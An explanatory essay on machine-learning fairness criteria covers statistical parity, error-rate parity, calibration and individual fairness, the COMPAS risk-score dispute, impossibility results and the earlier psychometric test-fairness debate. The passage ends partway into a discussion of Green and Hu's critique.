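# What Problem Are Fairness Criteria in Machine Learning Meant to Solve?

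## What do fairness criteria measure?

Fairness criteria are mathematical conditions on the predictions or decisions of a statistical model, which researchers propose as tests or requirements of fairness. The models help lenders, employers, universities and courts make decisions about people. Most criteria require some rate, such as the rate of loans granted or the rate of false alarms, to be equal across protected groups. These are groups defined by a trait, such as race or sex, on which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. Psychologists who studied educational tests wrote down similar conditions in the 1960s and 1970s. Computer scientists took up the subject much later, and many more joined them after a public dispute in 2016 over a program that scores criminal defendants. The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, cites three surveys that list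 eleven, twenty and twenty-one criteria, nearly all of which use the same few components.

### From a score to a table of errors

This kind of model learns from past cases. Each person's record contains features, such as income or earlier arrests, and an outcome, such as whether the person repaid a loan, which is called the target variable. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The model then gives each new person a score, which is higher the more often people with similar features had the outcome.

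Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. People above it get the positive prediction and people below it the negative one. "Positive" means only that the outcome is predicted to occur, and in a court that outcome may be a new arrest. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fair machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the simplest case. If the score is a true probability and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best threshold is one half. It rises as wrong positive predictions become more harmful.

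Comparing a model's predictions with what happened sorts people into the four cells of a confusion matrix. True positives had a positive prediction and the outcome, false positives had a positive prediction without the outcome, true negatives had neither, and false negatives had the outcome despite a negative prediction. Most of the rates in this literature are one of these counts divided by a total, and the choice of total changes what the rate measures. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who did not have the outcome. Dividing the same count by the number of people with a positive prediction gives the share of positive predictions that were wrong. The share that were right is the positive predictive value. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who had a negative prediction, and the negative predictive value is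 the share of negative predictions that were right.

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome. It does not depend on the model, so changing the threshold does not change it.

### Three ways to compare groups

A denotes a person's group, Y the actual outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not), Ŷ the prediction and R the score. *Classification* sorts the statistical criteria into three families, each of which requires one quantity to be equal for any two groups a and b.

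Statistical parity holds when equal shares of each group get the positive prediction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity or independence, does not use the actual outcome, so an outsider can check the decisions without knowing the outcomes. For the same reason, a perfectly accurate model would fail it whenever the outcome is more common in one group than in another. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, counted this among its serious flaws and proposed a condition that a perfect model always meets.

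Their condition is error-rate parity, which they called equalized odds and which the textbook calls separation. It requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equal opportunity is a looser version that keeps only the second line and is used when Y = 1 is the good outcome. In lending, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. It does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default.

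Calibration by group turns the question round and starts from the score. People with the same score must have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r

A stricter version also requires the frequency to match the score, so that in each group 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. This family of criteria is called sufficiency. For yes-or-no predictions, the closest criterion is predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values across groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity when a threshold is applied, because the people above the threshold in one group may have higher scores on average than those in another.

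Ordinary training tends to produce calibration. In the textbook's example, a standard model was trained to predict income using US census data from California, Texas and Florida. With no fairness step, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, eight numbers (four cells for each group) are enough to check every one of these conditions.

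### Criteria that do not compare group rates

The oldest idea is blindness, or fairness through unawareness, which means leaving the protected trait out of the model's inputs. This criterion is easy to satisfy but weak, because other features can jointly reveal the trait. In the textbook's example, a visit to pinterest.com is only a faint clue that an American visitor is a woman, but a browsing history contains many such clues, and together they indicate gender quite accurately. A model without the trait as an input can therefore make nearly the same predictions as a model that has it.

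Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed individual fairness instead, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. Their version needs a measure d(x, y) of how different two people are for the task at hand. The model M gives each person a set of probabilities over the possible decisions, and the condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Nearly all the moral content sits in d, and the formula gives no help with finding it. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they admitted that justifying access to such a measure was among the hardest parts of their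 scheme.

Counterfactual fairness relies on a causal model instead. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, called a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

X stands for the person's other features, and Ŷ(A←a′) stands for the prediction after setting the group to a′ in the causal model and updating everything that this changes.

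Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that cannot observe aggressive driving, which causes both accidents and a preference for red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but for reasons unrelated to how they drive. An insurer that prices by colour and ignores race will overcharge them. Kusner and colleagues showed that, in a simple linear model, adding race to the regression corrects this because the race term cancels the part of the colour preference that comes from race. The model in this example therefore meets their fairness criterion only if it includes race.

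*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race or gender while keeping all other attributes constant. This is a weaker test than Kusner and colleagues' version, which holds constant only what does not causally depend on the trait. The insurer's colour-only price passes the survey's test because the colour of the car stays fixed.

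Researchers also disagree about how much the causal model adds. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that every counterfactually fair model satisfies statistical parity, and that a trivial change makes any model with statistical parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) replies to that claim. If Rosenblatt is right, a criterion that appears to guarantee fairness to each individual in effect requires only equal selection rates across groups.

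### A worked example

Suppose a model is applied to two groups of 1,000 people, and half of group A and a fifth of group B have the outcome it predicts. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the people who have the outcome, and 80% of the people it flags have it. These figures determine every cell of each group's confusion matrix. In group A, 500 people have the outcome, so the model flags 400 of them. Since those 400 are 80% of everyone flagged, the model flags 500 people in total, 100 of them wrongly.

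| | A: flagged | A: not flagged | B: flagged | B: not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the outcome | 400 | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Does not have it | 100 | 400 | 40 | 760 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 200 | 800 |

The rates follow by division.

| Rate | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate (flagged ÷ everyone) | 50% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |
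| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| Negative predictive value | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 760 ÷ 800 = 95% |

Flagged people are equally likely to have the outcome in both groups, and the model misses the same share of true cases in each. Statistical parity still fails because the groups' flag rates differ by thirty percentage points. Error-rate parity fails because people without the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Sufficiency holds only for flagged people, since an unflagged person in group B is less likely to have the outcome than one in group A.

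None of this needs any difference in how the model handles the two groups. Chouldechova wrote down the identity that links the quantities, where p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the two error rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Only the first factor differs, and it depends on the base rate alone. The false positive rates would be equal if the model flagged 160 of group B's 800 people without the outcome instead of 40. It would then flag 320 people in group B, but only half of them would have the outcome, compared with four in five of those flagged in group A. Some version of this tradeoff applies to any imperfect model when base rates differ.

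### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, two sides of an argument about the COMPAS risk score each relied on a different row of such a table. Northpointe's COMPAS software scores a defendant's risk of a new offence from 1 to 10, using 137 questions about matters such as criminal record, family and attitudes, but not race. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016, the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*. The article used records from Broward County, and its subtitle called the software "biased against blacks".

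ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records. They counted a person as a reoffender if they were arrested again within two years, and treated any score of 5 or more (Northpointe's "medium" and "high" bands) as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
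| --- | --- | --- |
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica found that 45% of black defendants with no new arrest had a higher risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants with no new arrest. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone who reoffended, was more common for white reoffenders (48%) than for black reoffenders (28%).

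Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias. It relied on predictive parity, which compares how often people with higher scores in each group have a new arrest. ProPublica's own counts support Northpointe's case reasonably well, since 63% of the black defendants with higher scores and 59% of the white ones had a new arrest. The two sides were dividing the same people by different totals. The 805 black defendants who had higher scores but no new arrest make up 45% of the black defendants with no new arrest and 37% of the black defendants with higher scores. For the 349 white defendants who had higher scores but no new arrest, the corresponding figures are 23% and 41%. The errors fall mostly on black defendants by the first measure and slightly more on white defendants by the second.

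Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers outside the company, also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They borrowed the standard for bias in educational tests, under which a given score should correspond to the same average outcome in each group. The rearrest rates for white and black defendants were 29% and 35% in the low band, 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 73% and 75% in the high band. Adding race to a regression that already included the score did not significantly improve its fit. They also objected that COMPAS's designers had not built these scales for people awaiting trial, and that the reporters had combined the medium and high bands. But their own table still showed false positive rates of 22% for white defendants and 42% for black defendants. When they counted only the high band as a positive prediction, the rates were 5% and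 14%, which is a proportionally wider gap.

Northpointe also accused the reporters of ignoring base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered with a regression showing that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score after controlling for later reoffending, criminal history, age and gender. Flores and colleagues thought this regression was backwards because it used reoffending to explain a score that came earlier. Their objection has some force if the question is how well the score predicts reoffending, but ProPublica was asking who gets high scores.

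Both sets of figures could be right because the base rates differed. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest within two years. Chouldechova's identity shows that unequal base rates and roughly equal predictive values produce unequal error rates. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) made the same point to newspaper readers in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. Among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of the white and 61% of the black defendants reoffended. With rates that similar at every score, and different base rates, the gap ProPublica had found was bound to appear. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues added that rearrest may itself be a biased measure of offending. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an important error in the two-year data. The exact base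 rates therefore deserve some caution, though the algebra does not depend on them.

### Testing a model and building one

In its audit, ProPublica used predictions, outcomes and group membership to compute a rate for each group, and treated the gap between groups as evidence of bias. This method works on a model whose inner workings are secret, as Northpointe's were. Fleisher points out that the auditor assumes the criterion is a necessary condition of fairness, meaning that a model that violates it cannot be fair.

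Developers also use these formulas as constraints, looking for the model with the smallest error or largest profit among those that satisfy a chosen criterion. Fleisher observes that this treats satisfying the criterion as sufficient for a model to be fair. Developers can impose the criterion before training by transforming the data, during training as part of the optimisation, or after training by adjusting the output. Hardt and colleagues' method adjusts the output. It leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a threshold for each group, with some random draws where needed, so that the groups' error rates match with the lowest possible expected loss. The usual objection is that this method openly applies different thresholds to different groups.

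Credit scoring shows how much the choice of fairness constraint matters. *Classification* reworks an earlier case study using Federal Reserve data on about 174,000 people, assuming that a bad loan costs the lender six times what a good loan earns. In the original analysis, a single threshold for everyone made more profit than error-rate parity, which made more than statistical parity. Under statistical parity, the false positive rate for the Black group was over three times that for the Asian group. A false positive here is a loan to someone who then falls seriously behind on payments, and it is not obvious whether the loan helps or harms that person.

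The same doubt applies to the two groups of 1,000. Suppose a flag means a job offer and the outcome is doing the job well. Then unsuitable applicants from group A get offers four times as often as unsuitable applicants from group B, and if anyone has a complaint, it is presumably group B. If a flag instead means detention and the outcome is a new crime, people in group A who would not commit a new crime are jailed four times as often as their counterparts in group B, and group A has the complaint. The eight numbers are the same in both cases, and they would be the same whether the gap came from a spiteful official or from an unequal society that the official did not help create. An auditor who finds a gap of fifteen points, or a developer who closes it, still has to explain what wrong the gap was supposed to indicate.

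## Which wrongs might the criteria be aimed at?

On 10 July 2017, Solon Barocas, who co-wrote the textbook on fair machine learning, gave a talk at the AI Now conference called "What is the problem to which fair machine learning is the solution?" Narayanan (2025) reports in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that Barocas warned that many efforts to make algorithms fair might be affirmative action in disguise, and would meet resistance once people saw them that way. A developer who equalises loan approval rates across groups may be repairing a faulty model, or may be redistributing loans to make up for a wrong the model had no part in. Someone could easily support one of these projects and oppose the other.

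Barocas's question has several possible answers. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) reviewed the philosophical literature on discrimination and equality and concluded that "fairness" in this field is a placeholder for a variety of egalitarian concerns. In the chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan set out six accounts of why discrimination is wrong and concede that none of them covers every case. Together, the two works suggest six candidate wrongs, some of which fit a criterion much better than others.

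### Prejudice and the use of a protected trait

The clearest case of discrimination is an employer who rejects a woman because he thinks less of women. Binns groups together philosophers, including Richard Arneson, Thomas Scanlon and Annabelle Lever, who think discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's state of mind, such as hostility or contempt towards a group. A statistical model has no attitudes, so on this view it is doubtful that a model can discriminate at all, though the people around it can. A developer may build in a bias on purpose, or see a gap between groups and ignore it, and a model trained on past human judgments may reproduce the prejudices behind them.

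Blindness, which means leaving the trait out of the inputs, is the obvious criterion for preventing prejudice, but it does little to stop a determined employer, who can sort applicants by first name instead of sex. Calibration by group can detect prejudice. Suppose a prejudiced loan officer takes ten points off the score of every applicant from one group. Members of that group will then repay more often than other people with the same score, and a calibration test will reveal the difference. A gap in selection rates is much weaker evidence of prejudice, because unequal base rates can produce a gap even when no one is prejudiced.

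A related complaint is that someone has been judged as a member of a group and not as an individual. Binns gives the example of an employer who rejects a smoker because smokers are, on average, less productive. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer points out that an employer who uses an aptitude test instead is still generalising, this time from test scores to job performance, and that some people who do badly on the test would have done the job well. Read strictly, the complaint would rule out every predictive model. A more modest version applies only to needlessly coarse generalisations, such as a fire service excluding women when it could give everyone a fitness test. The remedy is then better information, and parity between groups does not measure how good the information is. Individual fairness comes closer, if it measures applicants' similarity by their fitness test results and not by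 their sex.

### Scores, errors and shares

Calibration by group has a more direct purpose, which is to make a score mean the same thing in every group. Without it, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, a decision-maker can have a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. For example, a judge has such a reason if he or she knows that people with a score of 0.3 reoffend 20% of the time in one group and 40% of the time in the other. *Relative notions of fairness* connects calibration with a narrow view of equality of opportunity, on which people who are similarly qualified today should have similar chances today, whatever the history behind their qualifications.

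However, passing the calibration test doesn't prove much. A model that gives everyone the average score is perfectly calibrated if the groups have the same base rate. A model is also perfectly calibrated if it carefully distinguishes good risks from bad ones in one group but gives everyone in the other group that group's average. A creditworthy person in the second group could reasonably feel wronged, and the test would not detect this difference in treatment.

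Error-rate parity suits a different complaint, that one group bears more of the cost of mistakes. If defendants who will not reoffend get higher scores in one group than in the other, Kleinberg and colleagues point out, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Chouldechova put a size on the burden. Imagine a court that gives a long penalty, t_max, to everyone above the threshold and a short one, t_min, to everyone below it. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between groups a and b is

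(t_max − t_min) × (FPR of group a − FPR of group b)

With penalties of two and twelve months, the fifteen-point gap in the earlier two-group example would add an average of a month and a half to the penalties of people in group A who would not reoffend.

*Relative notions of fairness* calls error-rate parity the hardest criterion to connect rigorously to any moral notion, even though unequal error rates seem clearly unjust. The paper tries to make the connection through harm to communities. Detaining people who would not have reoffended also harms their families and neighbourhoods, and if an already disadvantaged group bears more of this harm, its disadvantage may last longer. This argument supports only part of the criterion, because it concerns wrongful detention. Wrongful release harms public safety, and that harm depends on the total number of such mistakes, not on how they divide between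 groups. The argument may not even support equal false positive rates. Harm to a community is more naturally measured as a share of everyone in it, and by that measure the model wrongly flags 10% of group A and 4% of group B. That ratio of two and a half to one is still large, but smaller than the four to one ratio between the false positive rates.

The case for equal error rates is much easier to make for face recognition than for lending. Nobody is better qualified than anyone else to have a computer recognise their face, so nothing about the people themselves could justify more mistakes for one group. For lending, *Relative notions of fairness* gives a hypothetical example in which most defaults follow from layoffs that no lender could foresee, and one group holds more precarious jobs. The error rates would then differ between groups however much data the lender collected.

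Statistical parity compares the shares of a good that different groups receive, and it makes most sense when everyone has an equal claim to that good regardless of any prediction. Binns borrows the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different areas of life have their own standards of fair distribution. For example, most people accept tests for jobs but not for the right to vote. Airport security may be closer to voting than to hiring, because searching every group at the same rate may matter for social solidarity even if the base rates really differ.

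For jobs and loans, the argument has to be less direct. People differ in ability and ambition, but perhaps these differences average out across whole groups, so that unequal shares are a sign of unequal opportunities earlier. This is plausible for many groups and goods, but not all. Binns's counterexample is reoffending. If men reoffend more often than women, equal detention rates could keep women in prison longer despite their lower risk. Groups may also value the same thing differently. *Relative notions of fairness* mentions targeted advertising, which tells wealthier people about things they can afford and offers payday loans to people in financial trouble. And statistical parity, like the other two families of criteria, covers only the people who apply, so a bank that frightened off half the applicants from one group could satisfy it as well as before.

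### Past injustice and social standing

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has argued that a decision can be wrong because it compounds an earlier injustice. For example, someone who went to a bad school because of discrimination may apply to university with lower marks. If the university takes those marks at face value, the applicant loses out a second time because of the first wrong. This can happen even if the marks accurately predict the applicant's grades, and *Relative notions of fairness* accepts that avoiding this wrong can mean deliberately making less accurate predictions. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Binns quotes, goes further, arguing that crime rates partly reflect how other people have chosen to act, including what the majority has failed to do, so the majority cannot simply cite them to justify racial profiling.

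No comparison of group rates uses information about history, so none fits this wrong very well. The best match is individual fairness with an adjusted measure of similarity. For example, a university might decide that a score of 1200 on the SAT, an American college admissions test, under poor conditions is equivalent to 1400 under good ones. The economist John Roemer proposed a similar method, which sorts people into types by circumstances they are not responsible for, then compares those at the same percentile of effort within their own type. Texas uses a simpler rule that guarantees a place at a state-funded university to everyone in the top 10% of their high school class.

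It is hard to say where such adjustments should stop. *Relative notions of fairness* takes the idea as far as a bank lending a large sum to someone who cannot repay it, on the grounds that centuries of oppression explain why they cannot. That probably asks too much of a bank, and it might not help the borrower either. The chapter also distinguishes a middle view of equality of opportunity, in which the university or employer bears the burden when it makes the decision, from a broad view, in which taxpayers fund good schools for everyone so that the gap never opens.

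The last candidate is unequal social standing. Hellman and Benjamin Eidelson, another legal philosopher, argue that some decisions are wrong because they demean people, whatever the decision-maker believes about them. This helps explain why the list of protected groups is short. An employer who turned away left-handed people would be foolish, but would hardly change their position in society. If schools, landlords and lenders also turned them away, left-handed people would form something like a caste, and each further refusal would be much more serious. A single model's confusion matrix doesn't show whether other institutions also turn a group away.

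Some harms to people's standing don't involve a decision about any particular person. Binns cites research on word embeddings, numerical representations of words that a computer learns from large amounts of text, which found that they had picked up gender stereotypes from that text. This is a representational harm, which comes from how a group is portrayed, as opposed to an allocative harm, such as unfairly withholding a loan or a job. Because nothing is given or withheld, there are no selection rates or error rates to compare.

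| Candidate wrong | Closest criterion | What the two-group example contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prejudice or use of a protected trait | Blindness, with calibration as a check | No information about inputs or motives |
| Scores that mean different things | Calibration by group | 80% of flagged people have the outcome in both groups; among unflagged people, 20% in A and 5% in B |
| Unequal burdens of error | Error-rate parity | False positive rates of 20% and 5%; false negative rates of 20% in both |
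| Unequal shares of a good | Statistical parity | Selection rates of 50% and 20% |
| Compounding past injustice | Individual fairness with an adjusted measure of similarity | No information about why the base rates differ |
| Unequal social standing | None, except statistical parity in some civic settings | No information about the rest of society |

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova's identity follows from the definitions of the rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number with the outcome is pN, and the model flags a share of them equal to the true positive rate, TPR, which is 1 − FNR. The number of true positives is therefore

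TP = pN × TPR

The positive predictive value is TP/(TP + FP). Rearranging that gives the number of false positives:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate divides this number by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome. Substituting the two lines above, N cancels and leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The identity reproduces the false positive rates of 20% and 5% in the two-group example. It also implies that, if the predictive value stays at 80% in both groups, group A's false positive rate can fall to 5% only if its true positive rate falls to 20%. The model would then miss 400 of the 500 people in group A who have the outcome, compared with 40 of 200 in group B. Group B's false positive rate can't rise to 20% instead, because that would require a true positive rate of 320%.

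Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Their first condition is calibration within each group, in the strict sense that a fraction v of the people with score v have the outcome. The other two conditions are called "balance" and are a version of error-rate parity for scores. People with the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people without it. No way of assigning scores can meet all three conditions unless the available features allow perfect prediction or the two groups have the same base rate.

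The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome, so the average score equals the base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p

With a base rate of one half, this simplifies to x = 1 − y. With a base rate of one fifth, it becomes x = (1 − y)/4. Both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means that prediction is perfect, with everyone who has the outcome getting a score of 1 and everyone else getting 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would then satisfy all three conditions, though it would be useless for telling people apart.

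Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. When base rates differ, statistical parity (in the form of equal average scores) conflicts with calibration alone, because calibration forces each group's average score to equal its base rate, and with the two balance conditions together.

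The proof holds whether or not a computer produced the scores. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, stresses that a human judge who estimates risk faces the same constraint. Abandoning the software would therefore not remove the conflict.

### One dilemma or several problems?

Kleinberg and colleagues introduced their conditions as variants of one general goal, that the estimates should be equally effective whichever group a person belongs to. If that is right, the theorem means that nobody can fully achieve the goal. *Relative notions of fairness* says the results "simply reveal moral dilemmas", which would exist without any statistics. If, as Binns suggests, "fairness" is a placeholder, the conflict should not be very surprising, because there is no particular reason to expect conditions designed for separate problems to be compatible.

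The last reading seems closest to the truth, although it does not resolve every dilemma. Two criteria create a dilemma only when the wrongs behind them are both at stake in the same decision. If the purpose of equal treatment at the airport is to respect equal citizenship, then searching every group at the same rate may be the right policy, and the resulting difference in how often searches find something is not a second injustice. In bail decisions, however, a judge needs scores that mean the same thing for every defendant, and people who would not have reoffended have a complaint if their group is mistakenly jailed more often. Both concerns are serious, so the theorem does create a dilemma there.

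Even there, calibration applies to the information the judge receives, while unequal burdens come from what the judge does with it. Raghavan describes a result by Reich and Vijaykumar that uses this difference. An algorithm supplies calibrated scores, a human applies a threshold to them, and the scores can be designed so that the final decisions have equal error rates across groups. Chouldechova's identity still holds, so if base rates are unequal, the predictive values must differ between groups instead. But someone who wanted calibration only so that the scores would not mislead the judge may not mind that. A court could also reduce the burden of mistaken detention by detaining fewer people, without changing any scores.

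Raghavan concludes from the theorem that toolkits for testing models against fairness metrics, such as those published by IBM, Microsoft and Google, cannot set a minimum standard for every use. When base rates are unequal and prediction is imperfect, every model fails at least one of the tests. Someone has to decide which failure matters in the case at hand, and that requires an account of the wrong at issue.

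Binns would also ask why the base rates differ. The theorem takes them as given, but if past or present injustice caused the difference, that cause is part of the answer to the COMPAS dispute. Binns admits that identifying it does not determine which metric a court should use in the meantime.

### Beliefs about the recorded data

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) gave another explanation of why the criteria disagree. They argued that people who favour different criteria hold different beliefs, usually unstated, about how recorded data relate to people's real qualities.

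Their framework has three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities on which a decision-maker would ideally base the decision, such as an applicant's intelligence or grit. The observed space contains what someone has recorded, such as an IQ score or the answers to a survey about perseverance. The decision space contains the resulting decisions. Each space has a distance between any two people, and the framework defines fairness and bias by how much these distances change from one space to the next. A process is fair, in their sense, if people who are close together in the construct space end up close together in the decision space. This resembles the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues, who compared people's probabilities of receiving each possible decision instead of the decisions themselves.

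The construct space can't be observed, so a decision-maker has to assume something about it. One option is to assume that the distance between any two people in the recorded data differs from their distance in the construct space by at most some small amount, such as 0.01. Friedler and colleagues call this assumption "what you see is what you get". A decision-maker who believes it can be confident that treating people with similar records similarly means treating similar people similarly.

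The alternative begins with structural bias, in which the recording process distorts differences between groups more than differences within them. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that some verbal SAT questions work differently for African American students. Structural bias alone does not determine what the groups would look like without the distortion, so people who believe in it usually add the assumption that "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities in the construct space. Equal outcomes for groups then follow naturally, and Friedler and colleagues proved that, if the assumption is true, a rule that treats groups alike avoids discrimination as they define it.

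If the records are accurate and the groups really differ, statistical parity gives some people worse decisions than less qualified members of another group. Individual fairness treats people according to their records, so if the records are distorted, the decisions will be too. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether the records are accurate, which cannot be determined from the data. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) also emphasises this difficulty in its account of the framework.

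Calling these positions beliefs about the world is slightly misleading, because Friedler and colleagues allow a second interpretation of "we're all equal". On this interpretation, the groups do differ at the time of the decision, but the decision-maker should act as if they did not, because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control. The two interpretations share the same mathematics but are very different morally. Under the first, the test is inaccurate, which better measurement could in principle confirm or refute. Under the second, the test is accurate but the university should partly disregard it, which is Hellman's worry about compounding injustice. Two admissions officers could disagree about whether to do so even if they agreed on every fact about the applicants.

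Friedler and colleagues designed the framework for the argument between individual fairness and statistical parity, and it explains that argument better than the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which people to compare. Different beliefs about the records cannot have divided them, because both counted new arrests as the outcome and computed their rates from the same kind of records.

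### The same argument fifty years earlier

American psychologists had already debated much of this. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the earlier debate to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether the tests that colleges and employers used were illegally discriminatory. In 1966, Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as giving people who are equally likely to succeed in a job unequal chances of getting it, which is close to individual fairness. In the same year, Anne Cleary defined a test as biased against a group if predictions from the common regression line were consistently too high or too low for its members. Cleary tested for this by comparing black and white students' SAT scores and college grades at three state-supported colleges, and found little sign of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted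 black students' grades.

Cleary's condition resembles calibration. Critics soon objected, as ProPublica would in 2016, that a test can meet it and still produce different false positive and false negative rates when base rates differ. Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. The model in the two-group example satisfies this exactly, since it flags 500 people in group A, where 500 have the outcome, and 200 in group B, where 200 do. Thorndike's ratio has no common name in machine learning today. Someone who adopted it would find nothing wrong with a model that fails both statistical parity and error-rate parity.

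Also in 1971, Richard Darlington rewrote these ideas as conditions on correlations, which made them easy to compare. Each condition fixes how strongly the group (A) and the test score (R) may correlate. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2 between the group and the outcome (Y), and of 0.5 between the score and the outcome.

| Condition | Permitted correlation of group and score | Nearest modern criterion |
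| --- | --- | --- |
| r(A,R) = r(A,Y) ÷ r(R,Y), from Cleary | 0.4 | Sufficiency |
| r(A,R) = r(A,Y), from Thorndike | 0.2 | None |
| r(A,R) = r(A,Y) × r(R,Y) | 0.1 | Error-rate parity |
| r(A,R) = 0 | 0 | Statistical parity |

The matches with modern criteria are exact only if the variables are normally distributed. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's conditions are incompatible unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group membership, the same two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found forty-five years later. Thorndike's condition lies midway between the ones above and below it in the table, but Darlington noted that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

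In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, now called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described equal positive predictive values without recommending them. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick described the full version of error-rate parity and a condition requiring both predictive values to be equal. Like Linn, they were only exploring possibilities. Some of these psychologists, including Cleary, saw fairness as a property of the test itself, while Thorndike, Cole and Linn saw it as a property of how someone uses the test. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, machine learning researchers have mostly left this difference implicit.

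After a special issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement* in 1976, the search for a formula largely stopped. In 2001, Cole judged that three decades of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair. Several of the psychologists had come to think that the dispute over formulas was really a disagreement about values. "Values are implicit in the models," Linn wrote in 1976, and people needed to discuss them openly. Novick and Petersen thought that the fairness criteria were hiding the real problem, which was to find a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people. Darlington had suggested replacing "cultural fairness" with "cultural optimality", where a number k represents how much predictive accuracy an institution is willing to give up to admit more members of a group. Few institutions would want to publish their k, but doing so would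 have told applicants what the institution was trying to do.

Government officials tried a group adjustment without settling the question of values. In 1981, without any public debate, the United States Employment Service began ranking each job-seeker's test result only against those of people from the same ethnic group. By the mid-1980s this "race-norming" had caused a heated controversy of the kind Barocas later warned about, and Congress banned it in 1991.

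## Do researchers say which harm they are measuring?

In the workshop paper *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) gave machine learning researchers a version of the psychologists' warning. They argued that work on fairness assumed that fairness has a general definition that applies in any setting, and that any system meeting this definition is fair and produces fair results. If both assumptions were true, a researcher could certify a model as fair without knowing whether it assessed tenants or prisoners, and without saying what wrong the definition was meant to prevent.

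Green and Hu began by criticising individual fairness for not specifying what makes two people similar. Dwork and colleagues had already acknowledged this gap, so the criticism is a little hard on them.

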